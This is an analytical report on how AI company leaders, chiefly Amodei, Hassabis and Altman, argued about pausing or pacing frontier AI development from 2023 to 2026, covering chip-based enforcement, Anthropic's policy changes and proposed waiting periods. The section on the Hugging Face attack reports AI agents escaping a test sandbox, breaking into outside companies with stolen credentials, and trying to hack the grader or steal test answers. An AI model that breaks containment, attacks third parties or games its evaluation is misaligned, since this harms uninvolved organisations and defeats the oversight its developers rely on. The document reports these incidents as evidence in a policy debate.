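| June 2026 | Anthropic | Slowing or pausing AI | The world should have the option |
| Date unclear | Demis Hassabis | The pause letter | Would not have helped |

### Amodei's case against stopping

On 6 August 2025, eleven weeks before the superintelligence statement, Amodei said in a podcast interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that he was "not at all an advocate" of stopping or pausing the technology. He thought it was "just not possible" to do so, because geopolitical adversaries would make the technology anyway. He also said that when he had proposed even slight restraints, he had found "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

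A treaty might deal with the adversaries. The capital belongs to investors, presumably including some of Anthropic's own, and a law could overrule them if enough voters wanted it. Amodei was describing the political odds against a pause. He did not say in these remarks whether he would welcome a pause if the odds improved.

Amodei set out the argument at greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates to 26 January. Near the end of the essay, he called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that powerful AI comes from a simple combination of data and raw computation, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian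 countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a promise to stop.

Amodei did think a "slight moderation" was possible. Democratic countries could refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies, which would hold the autocracies back for a few years. The democracies could then use part of that lead to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. Industry standards and regulation would restrain the race between companies within democracies.

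At the start of the essay, he gave a different reason for holding back, arguing that government intervention can destroy economic value, often backfires, and coerces people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He wanted limited rules for the time being and saw "a decent chance" that much stronger action would eventually be warranted, but thought it would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January 2026.

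These two positions are hard to reconcile. If rivals make a halt impossible, better evidence of danger will not change that unless there is some way to bring the rivals in. Amodei may have assumed that evidence frightening enough to persuade Washington would also persuade Beijing. That hope is reasonable, but it is also a reason to prepare an agreement before the evidence arrives. The blogger thezvi, who considered the pause letter a mistake, still complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down. He guessed that Amodei felt unable to raise the subject in public.

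### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis spoke together at Davos the week before the essay came out. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, while Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years. Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get the change right, and that this would require some coordination.

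Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timelines and asked why the companies could not slow down to match them. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, who chaired the discussion, told him he could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the only competition left would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

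This was a considerable change from 2023, when Sundar Pichai had treated competition from other companies as enough reason not to pause. Amodei now thought that problem could be solved and saw China as almost the only obstacle. But he named only one competitor, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were not on the stage. He also did not explain why he and Hassabis had to wait for export policy to change before they started to work anything out.

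At the end of the session, Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI would take longer. One of the two men answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The World Economic Forum's transcript, generated by speech-recognition software, attributes the answer to Hassabis, but Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes it to Amodei. The difference matters little because both men had already said much the same.

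Hassabis went further in another Davos session. According to Transformer, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered, "I think so." Of the other seven non-signatories, only Musk, who signed the pause letter in 2023, is known to have gone as far by then. Hassabis's answer supports a joint halt like the one the letter's signatories wanted, with the wider participation he had found missing from the letter. But it committed him to very little, because the question was hypothetical, he could be confident that every company and country would not join soon, and he did not offer to help persuade them.

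Hassabis was fairly consistent about this over the following months. In January 2026, he told Semafor that it might be good if progress turned out slower than people expected (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). At the Stanford Graduate School of Business in June 2026, he was still warning about a race to the bottom among the labs and asking for smart regulation.

Transformer described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, a version of the collective action problem that Kevin Roose had put to Pichai in 2023. The description fits what Hassabis and Amodei said. But players in the textbook version cannot talk to each other or make enforceable deals, while Hassabis and Amodei were talking on a stage and were free to publish the terms on which their companies would slow down. Doing so would not have put either company at a disadvantage, because terms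 that depend on others' consent would not require it to slow down until the others accepted.

### Rivals, above all China

The argument about rivals depends on two premises. The first is that at least one capable developer would continue through any pause. The second is that the result would be worse than the present race, because that developer would be less careful or would misuse the power it gained.

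The evidence for the first premise is good if the United States stops alone. Hassabis has said that China's leading companies may be only six months behind the frontier, though he doubted whether they could yet innovate beyond it. He rated ByteDance the most capable of them. Supporters of a prohibition accept a similar figure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The institute's researchers think AI companies are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before somebody builds it.

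However, both of the Future of Life Institute's texts asked for more than a pause by the United States alone, so the disagreement is over whether China would join and whether anyone could verify compliance. In their paper on how the superintelligence statement's prohibition could work in practice, Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would offer other countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and use sanctions to pressure those that refused. Without enforcement beyond the two leading countries, they expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years.

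The scheme depends on tracking chips, which inspectors can physically count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would follow new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might report whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

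This is the best reply to Amodei's claim that no enforcement mechanism exists, and his own essay supports it. He thought export controls could delay autocracies by years and noted that they "appear to mostly just work". They can only work if powerful AI needs chips that a few countries can track and withhold, and monitoring a joint halt would rely on the same condition. However, the United States can restrict chip sales without China's consent, but would need that consent to inspect Chinese data centres, and China would want to inspect American ones in return.

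Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposal does not exist and that advances in AI could make the scheme less effective. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of chips, so the coalition would have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. They suggest drawing on experience with existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a government that suspected cheating on research might have no good way to confirm it.

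The second premise depends heavily on which danger one fears most. If it is that an authoritarian government will use AI to dominate other countries, it matters a great deal who finishes first. If it is that nobody can control the system, a Chinese superintelligence would be about as bad for both countries as an American one, and both governments have a selfish reason to stop. Amodei takes both dangers seriously and wrote that efforts to address them are in tension. Scher and colleagues worry far more about loss of control than about the other dangers, so they are willing to give up the American lead.

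Executives who worry about China also disagree on what to do about it. Amodei told G7 leaders that an American-led coalition of democracies should control access to the technology and "isolate common adversaries". Altman rejected this and said that, once guardrails were in place, "we must err toward human liberty". A coalition built to isolate China would probably make a joint halt harder to negotiate. Even thezvi, who agreed with Amodei about chip exports, thought his adversarial framing was unhelpful.

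Hassabis also raised an objection that would apply even to a pause that everybody joined. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, he said, a gifted programmer in a garage might own a home computer as powerful as a data centre, and could make in one jump the progress that a few large companies would otherwise have made gradually and in view. This objection has little force against a six-month pause, because hardware does not improve that much in half a year, but it matters more for the superintelligence statement, which has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues' limit partly answers it, because the limit is measured in H100 equivalents and a better chip therefore uses up more of the allowance. But if ordinary computers ever became that powerful, inspectors would have to monitor homes and offices, much as Altman and his co-founders warned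 in 2023.

Even if somebody will eventually build superintelligence, it doesn't follow that it has to happen soon. Amodei wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humans invented the transistor. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, started from a similar view but reached a different conclusion. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers accept that people cannot prevent superintelligence but want to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready.

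### The benefits a ban would forfeit

The executives often listed the benefits they expected from AI. At Davos, Amodei spoke of curing cancer and eradicating tropical diseases, and Hassabis of new sources of energy. OpenAI's November post mentions materials science, climate modelling and personalised education. They usually offered these benefits as reasons to build AI and seldom as explicit reasons to reject a ban. Collison made the connection when he interviewed Amodei in August, suggesting that the big risk might be too much regulation, because slower progress would deprive people of a great deal of welfare.

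Amodei has suggested that AI could raise economic growth to between 10% and 20% a year. At 10%, an economy doubles in a little over seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%. People with fatal illnesses would lose most from a delay, because they would not live long enough to use a cure that arrived ten years late.

The usual reply is that a delay postpones the benefits, while a catastrophe would destroy them for good. Suppose that waiting *T* years lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *d*, and that the benefits would otherwise last *N* years and be equally valuable each year. Waiting gives up about *T* years of benefits and preserves *d* × *N* years on average, so it is worthwhile if *d* is greater than *T*/*N*. If the benefits would last a thousand years, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one percentage point. Someone who counts only the next 50 years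 would need a reduction of more than 20 points.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, made a related argument in a 2014 essay, *On Progress and Prosperity*. He cited a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson to show that economic growth cannot continue indefinitely. If growth continued at 1% of its present rate for 1% of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as the whole of modern society. Material progress must therefore level off long before then, and people in the distant future will live at roughly the same level whether that progress arrives a little sooner or later. On this view, speeding up AI helps people in the next few generations, but avoiding extinction also helps everyone after them.

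The weak point is the value placed on those later people. Most of us care far more about our parents and children than about strangers thousands of years from now, and governments behave the same way. For a voter who thinks like this, *N* is small and the lost benefits matter a lot. But a catastrophe would also kill that voter and their children, so a large enough risk would still justify waiting.

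How much a ban would forfeit also depends on which systems the benefits require. Hassabis's favourite example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. It is nowhere near outperforming humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the superintelligence statement would not have prohibited it. He complained at Davos that the industry was not doing enough work of that kind. OpenAI expected AI to make small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but did not say that these required superintelligence. A narrow prohibition might therefore preserve many of the promised benefits, though probably not those that need an AI better than the best scientists in every field at once.

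A prohibition strict enough to enforce would have greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI systems but would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a chip performs. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, so nobody would be allowed to train another model on the scale of either one. They acknowledge that the ban would give up beneficial capabilities, burden industry and financial markets, and might last for decades. These drawbacks matter when judging the superintelligence statement, even though today's tools would survive.

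### Terms too vague to enforce

A third complaint, which Amodei and Hassabis did not make, is that no government could enforce the superintelligence statement as worded. Companies need to know in advance whether a training run is legal. "Superintelligence" describes what a finished system can do, which developers often can't predict before training. "Broad scientific consensus" needs a list of scientists and a way to count them. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a legislative vote or a referendum, and in the institute's own poll, how cautious people seemed varied considerably with the question.

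The companies' use of the word "superintelligence" adds to the confusion. Zuckerberg wants to give each person a "personal superintelligence", and Suleyman's humanist version is supposed to operate within limits. Either might turn out to be a very good product that falls well short of outperforming humans at nearly everything. Amodei avoids the term but gives a fuller definition of what he calls "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel prize-winner in most relevant fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even this definition doesn't include a test that an inspector could apply.

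Stuart Russell answered at the statement's launch that it only proposes to require adequate safety measures first. If he is right, vagueness is normal at this stage, and a short call for prohibition need not contain the regulations. Legislatures routinely require that a medicine be safe before anyone sells it and leave a regulator to decide which trials count as proof. The developer has to prove that the product is safe, and uncertainty is a reason to keep it off the market.

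The comparison with medicines is imperfect because drug regulators know roughly how to test a drug, while nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a superintelligence is controllable. A company could reasonably worry that the requirement would become a permanent ban. Supporters could reply that no one should be building a system without knowing how to show that it is safe.

Scher and colleagues replace the vague words with numbers. Besides the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, they would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² and leave smaller ones alone. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. To be sure of catching a superintelligent system, the rule would prohibit a great many that are not superintelligent. Their agreement would also leave decisions to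 an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, which is clearer than requiring "strong public buy-in" but gives the public much less say.

OpenAI has accepted a standard about as vague as the statement's. It wrote in November that nobody should release a superintelligent system unless they can "robustly align and control" it, but did not define "robustly" or say who would judge. The important difference is that OpenAI's standard applies to deployment, while the signatories' applies to development. A company could train a superintelligence and study it internally without violating OpenAI's standard. That is acceptable if the system is harmless until release, but a rule about deployment would apply too late if an uncontrolled system could escape or deceive its makers during training.

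### Promises to stop under certain conditions

Anthropic once went further towards a pause than Amodei's remarks of 2025 suggest. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that if the problem of AI safety was close to unsolvable, the right course might include "halting AI progress in the meantime". Because signs of this might appear suddenly, Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it might be in such a situation unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

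That September, the company made part of this a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, and each level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised that if a model's capabilities outran the safeguards, it would stop training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. This conditional pause was announced as the six months requested in the pause letter were ending. Unlike the letter, the policy stated what would cause training to stop and what would allow it to resume. However, Anthropic would judge its own compliance and could rewrite the policy.

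Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change came four weeks after Amodei's essay and follows the same reasoning that if a careful company stops and a less careful one does not, the less careful company will soon have the leading model, and the world may be no safer.

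That is a serious argument, but limiting the pledge to times when a company has a long lead removes most of its value. A company with a long lead can pause without falling behind, so it gives up little by promising to pause only then. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one of them could be bound at any time, and in a close race none would be. Close races are also when companies are most tempted to skip safety work. Outsiders could learn something about Anthropic's priorities from the original pledge because keeping it would have required a sacrifice.

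Harlan Stewart, a critic whom thezvi quotes, had already noticed a related reversal in the January essay. In 2023 Anthropic had said it would assume the danger might be extreme until the evidence showed otherwise, but in 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before supporting stronger action. Amodei could answer that he was writing about laws that bind everybody, which need more justification than a company's private caution. But Anthropic weakened its rule for itself in February.

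In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that safety research could inform a global decision on "whether the whole field should slow development" as systems approached recursive self-improvement. It also wanted the leading labs to agree on ways to reduce the pressure to race. In the same post, it argued that AI at about the current level should face minimal additional regulation, again reserving restraint for systems more advanced than those it was selling. It didn't name a measurement that would show when to slow down, or promise to slow down on its own.

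Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. This resembles the agency that Altman had proposed in May 2023, with slowing down now an explicit part of its job. (By September 2026 OpenAI was also promising to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, a commitment of the kind Anthropic had dropped.)

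In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. This is compatible with Amodei's view in January that a halt was untenable, because the option does not yet exist and would have to be built. The statement also includes what thezvi had found missing from the essay. But governments cannot use such an option until someone develops a way to verify a pause and persuades China to accept inspection, and Amodei had said he could not see how to achieve either.

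## July to December 2026: support for a slower pace, but not for a halt

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. On 28 July, employees of Anthropic and its main competitors asked the US government to help create that option. They wrote in the pacing letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and that the government should support an international effort to develop them. They were especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, possibly faster than people can understand or control.

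The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He thought they wanted the companies to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

The pacing letter's signatories wanted a means of checking first, whereas the pause letter's signatories wanted the labs to stop immediately and did not explain how anyone would check. The same tools would also work for a halt, because an inspector who can confirm that a company is training slowly can confirm that it is not training at all. People who wanted a pause could therefore sign the pacing letter too, and Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, two of the DeepMind researchers who had signed the pause letter, did so.

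The software developer akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62, leaving only 18 for all other companies combined, including Microsoft and xAI.

Dario Amodei is the only one of the nine executives among the senior people at the head of the list. The organisers evidently put the best-known names first, so Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who do not appear there, had very probably not signed by then. Some of their most senior colleagues had, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Nine months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had named no top executive of these companies among the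 supporters of its superintelligence statement. People signed the pacing letter as individuals, so the 330 signatures from OpenAI did not commit the company to anything.

The US government was already holding back some AI products. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Pichai had said in 2023 that a pause could not work without governments, and these cases suggest that the US government can restrain a company. But releases are public, whereas to stop a training run, officials would need to know what was happening inside a data centre. The signatories wanted help with tools for finding this out.

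### The attack on Hugging Face

A week before the pacing letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well two systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, could carry out cyberattacks. The test ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to get out, then used stolen credentials and further security flaws to enter Hugging Face's live systems.

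Nolan reported that the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, were trying to steal the answers to the test. Amodei later described an attempt to hack the "grader", the software that scored the agents. He wrote that a swarm of them had attacked targets unrelated to the task, and that some had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The accounts differ on the agents' immediate aim, but in both the agents were breaking the rules to do well in a test.

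Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own systems had carried it out during testing. That delay is probably the most worrying detail for anyone relying on a company to supervise its models. OpenAI then deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by three companies besides OpenAI over the next two months. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta said that its Muse model had reached the internet during a badly configured test and hacked another company. Google acknowledged that Gemini had broken into three companies.

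These attacks did little economic damage, but executives cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he reached this forecast. The attack is good evidence that companies could not reliably contain their agents, but much weaker evidence of how soon those agents could do damage on that scale.

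### Amodei's proposal of 12 September

In the days before Amodei published his essay, several people at the leading companies called for a slowdown. Pachocki wrote that companies should coordinate to slow future development as needed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the pacing letter, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 11 September, Altman said that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, preferably with the rest of the industry, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

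The next day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and Hugging Face had been attacked. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should be able to slow down, so the attack seems to have strengthened an existing concern.

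He proposed a three-step plan to give safety work time to keep up with the models' capabilities, and wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

First, each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, including desks, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company was following the safety practices it claimed to follow, look at training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and compared the arrangement with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

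The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of these agreements might count as illegal collusion, so Amodei thought the companies would need government help, including some exemptions from US antitrust law.

The third step was an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, above all the United States and China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the easiest agreement would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

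In January, Amodei had considered a substantial slowdown untenable and only a "slight moderation" possible. By September he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He had already argued that democracies could use part of their lead over China to proceed more carefully, so this isn't clearly a reversal. His sense of urgency changed more. In January he had wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before supporting much stronger action, and he now believed there was such evidence. He still worried that China might break an agreement and gain a decisive advantage.

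### What a company would do with the time

Amodei also rejected the pause letter in hindsight. He thought pausing or slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what a company would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents, and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he now wanted companies to use the time to improve their operational discipline, align their models better with human values, study what happens inside them, and test them more thoroughly.

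Some research on dangerous behaviour has to happen after models become capable enough for researchers to learn from studying them, but before models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed both dates by about six months and left the time between them unchanged. A slowdown after the first date delays only the second, so researchers gain all of the extra time with models worth studying. If Amodei is right that the first date came after 2023, a pause in 2026 would help this kind of research far more than a pause in 2023 would have.

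But much of the work proposed in the pause letter, such as writing shared safety protocols and setting up regulators, did not depend on advanced models. Such work can start at any time before *B*, so an extra six months in 2023 would have helped. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could have let outside evaluators work in their offices in 2023 without waiting for a model more advanced than GPT-4. Banks had supervisors in their offices long before capable AI agents existed.

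The signatories also wanted technical work on making existing systems safer. Amodei's bacteria comparison is fairer here, because methods that worked on GPT-4 might not have worked on later models, but it still goes too far. AutoGPT, which Gary Marcus had warned the Senate about in May 2023, was already a primitive agent, and researchers could have started practising how to contain and monitor such systems while their failures still did little harm.

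Anthropic's conduct is further evidence against Amodei's verdict. The company wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, so it evidently did not think that was too early. Amodei could reply that Anthropic did this without a pause, and that rules written too early may target the wrong dangers. Both points are reasonable, but they show only that this work didn't require a pause, not that there was nothing useful to do.

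He also argued for slowing down because society needed more time for public debate about how to use AI. This argument applied at least as much in 2023, when politicians had only just begun to discuss the subject.

### Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg respond

Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He also adopted a rival's commitment by promising independent evaluators employee-like access. This was new for the head of OpenAI, since in 2023 neither he nor Pichai had publicly offered to match another company's restraint. Evaluator access lets others check a promise to slow down but does not itself slow development, and Altman had not yet made such a promise in measurable terms.

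He used "pacing" in the same sense as Amodei. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he expected AI progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases have significant costs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In an interview published that day, he called it unacceptable to take roughly a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

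OpenAI's written policy went slightly further. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI was willing to discuss a stop as a possible result of an agreed process, but it was not asking for a stop. Altman said the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

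Musk wrote only, "Dario is right." NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI* mentioned this alongside his support for the pause letter. The two positions differ, because Amodei had just said that he did not want to halt training and that the 2023 proposal had made little sense. Musk did not say whether he agreed with that part. Neither NDTV nor The Business Times reports that he promised to let evaluators into xAI or to delay a model.

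Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the "details need working through". He had resigned as Google DeepMind's chief executive the month before, so his approval did not commit Google. The Tribune's opinion article *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* describes Hassabis's work on his own governance proposal, a body through which government and industry would jointly set safety standards. It objects that such a body would give companies too much influence over their own oversight, and suggests that Amodei's plan might be an attempt to pre-empt regulation.

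ABC News reported that Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown and that some technology leaders were "bristling at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own". That was probably part of his objection. His position was consistent with his earlier optimism.

The Business Times and NDTV quote no reply from Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella or Mustafa Suleyman. The lack of a quoted reply from Pichai matters particularly because he still had authority over Google's AI work. Google kept releasing models that autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost from the financial site ZeroHedge and a weak source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company can release models while slowing its research, so the releases don't prove that Google rejected pacing, but they aren't evidence that Google had adopted it either.

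President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. This made the second and third steps of Amodei's plan unlikely in the short term, because both relied on Trump's government.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI later wrote that it had paused "training and evaluation of our most capable models" that month to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". On 28 September it also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

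OpenAI appears to have paused unilaterally, without waiting for Google or Anthropic, although the executives had argued for years that a company could not usefully stop alone. The pause did not cover all of OpenAI's models, and the company did not say in its November account how long it lasted or what condition ended it, so outsiders can't compare it with the six months requested in 2023. Still, OpenAI judged some dangers serious enough to justify a halt even though competitors might gain from it.

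OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Pichai had raised much the same problem in 2023, but OpenAI had stopped before raising it.

### Amodei's second proposal, 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed that people could build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In February, Anthropic had dropped its formal pledge to stop. The new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot test.

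In September he had discussed a speed limit as something for governments to negotiate internationally. He now wanted the US Congress to adopt one. It would be part of a law based on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
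3. Every frontier AI company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would observe a waiting period before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is the speed limit. After training a model, a company would have to wait before using it to write code and run experiments for the next one. In the meantime, people would study the new model, and the company would rely on its older models for that research. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He wanted to prevent what he called "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thought this might become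 possible in the near future and would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company.

Under the fifth principle, a government agency could refuse to let a company train its next model if the company could not improve its safeguards enough. The refusal could last for months or years. Amodei opposed a general pause but would let officials stop individual companies in this way.

Anthropic adopted weaker measures for itself. When a model advanced the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it in research on future models' capabilities, with safety work exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* noted how much shorter this was than the period Amodei recommended for the law. He called the wait an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it.

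The company had also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. To make sensitive models harder to steal, it was also training them on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

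Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

### How much time these measures would gain

WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. That comparison is useful for measuring the commercial risk Anthropic was taking, but it doesn't measure how long the delay postpones dangerous AI, which a critic of the company would want to know.

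In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated this with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers could keep improving their methods during the delay, so the postponed training run would presumably produce a better model than it would have in November.

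Lifland was more enthusiastic about waiting periods, because a company would have to observe one each time it improved its models. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) made a much simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that Anthropic would no longer be able to control its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress would stop during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He considered this estimate generous to Amodei and still found the offer wholly inadequate.

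| Waiting period | Lifland: delay until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland: delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | Six full waits, on Häggström's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 84 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 360 to 540 days |

Häggström calculated only the 14-day figure, and the last entry extends his method to the longer periods. His totals are much larger than Lifland's, mainly because he assumed research would stop during each wait. In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which might already be very useful. Lifland's estimates are medians from wide ranges, and he assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. His estimates depend on an uncertain theory of how AI will speed up research, but they are more realistic than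 a count of the waiting days.

Even on Lifland's figures, Amodei's proposed law would not give researchers the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September. Its other provisions might add time, especially if an agency lengthened the waits or blocked models. But a longer wait would use up more of the American lead over China unless China accepted one too. A five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead.

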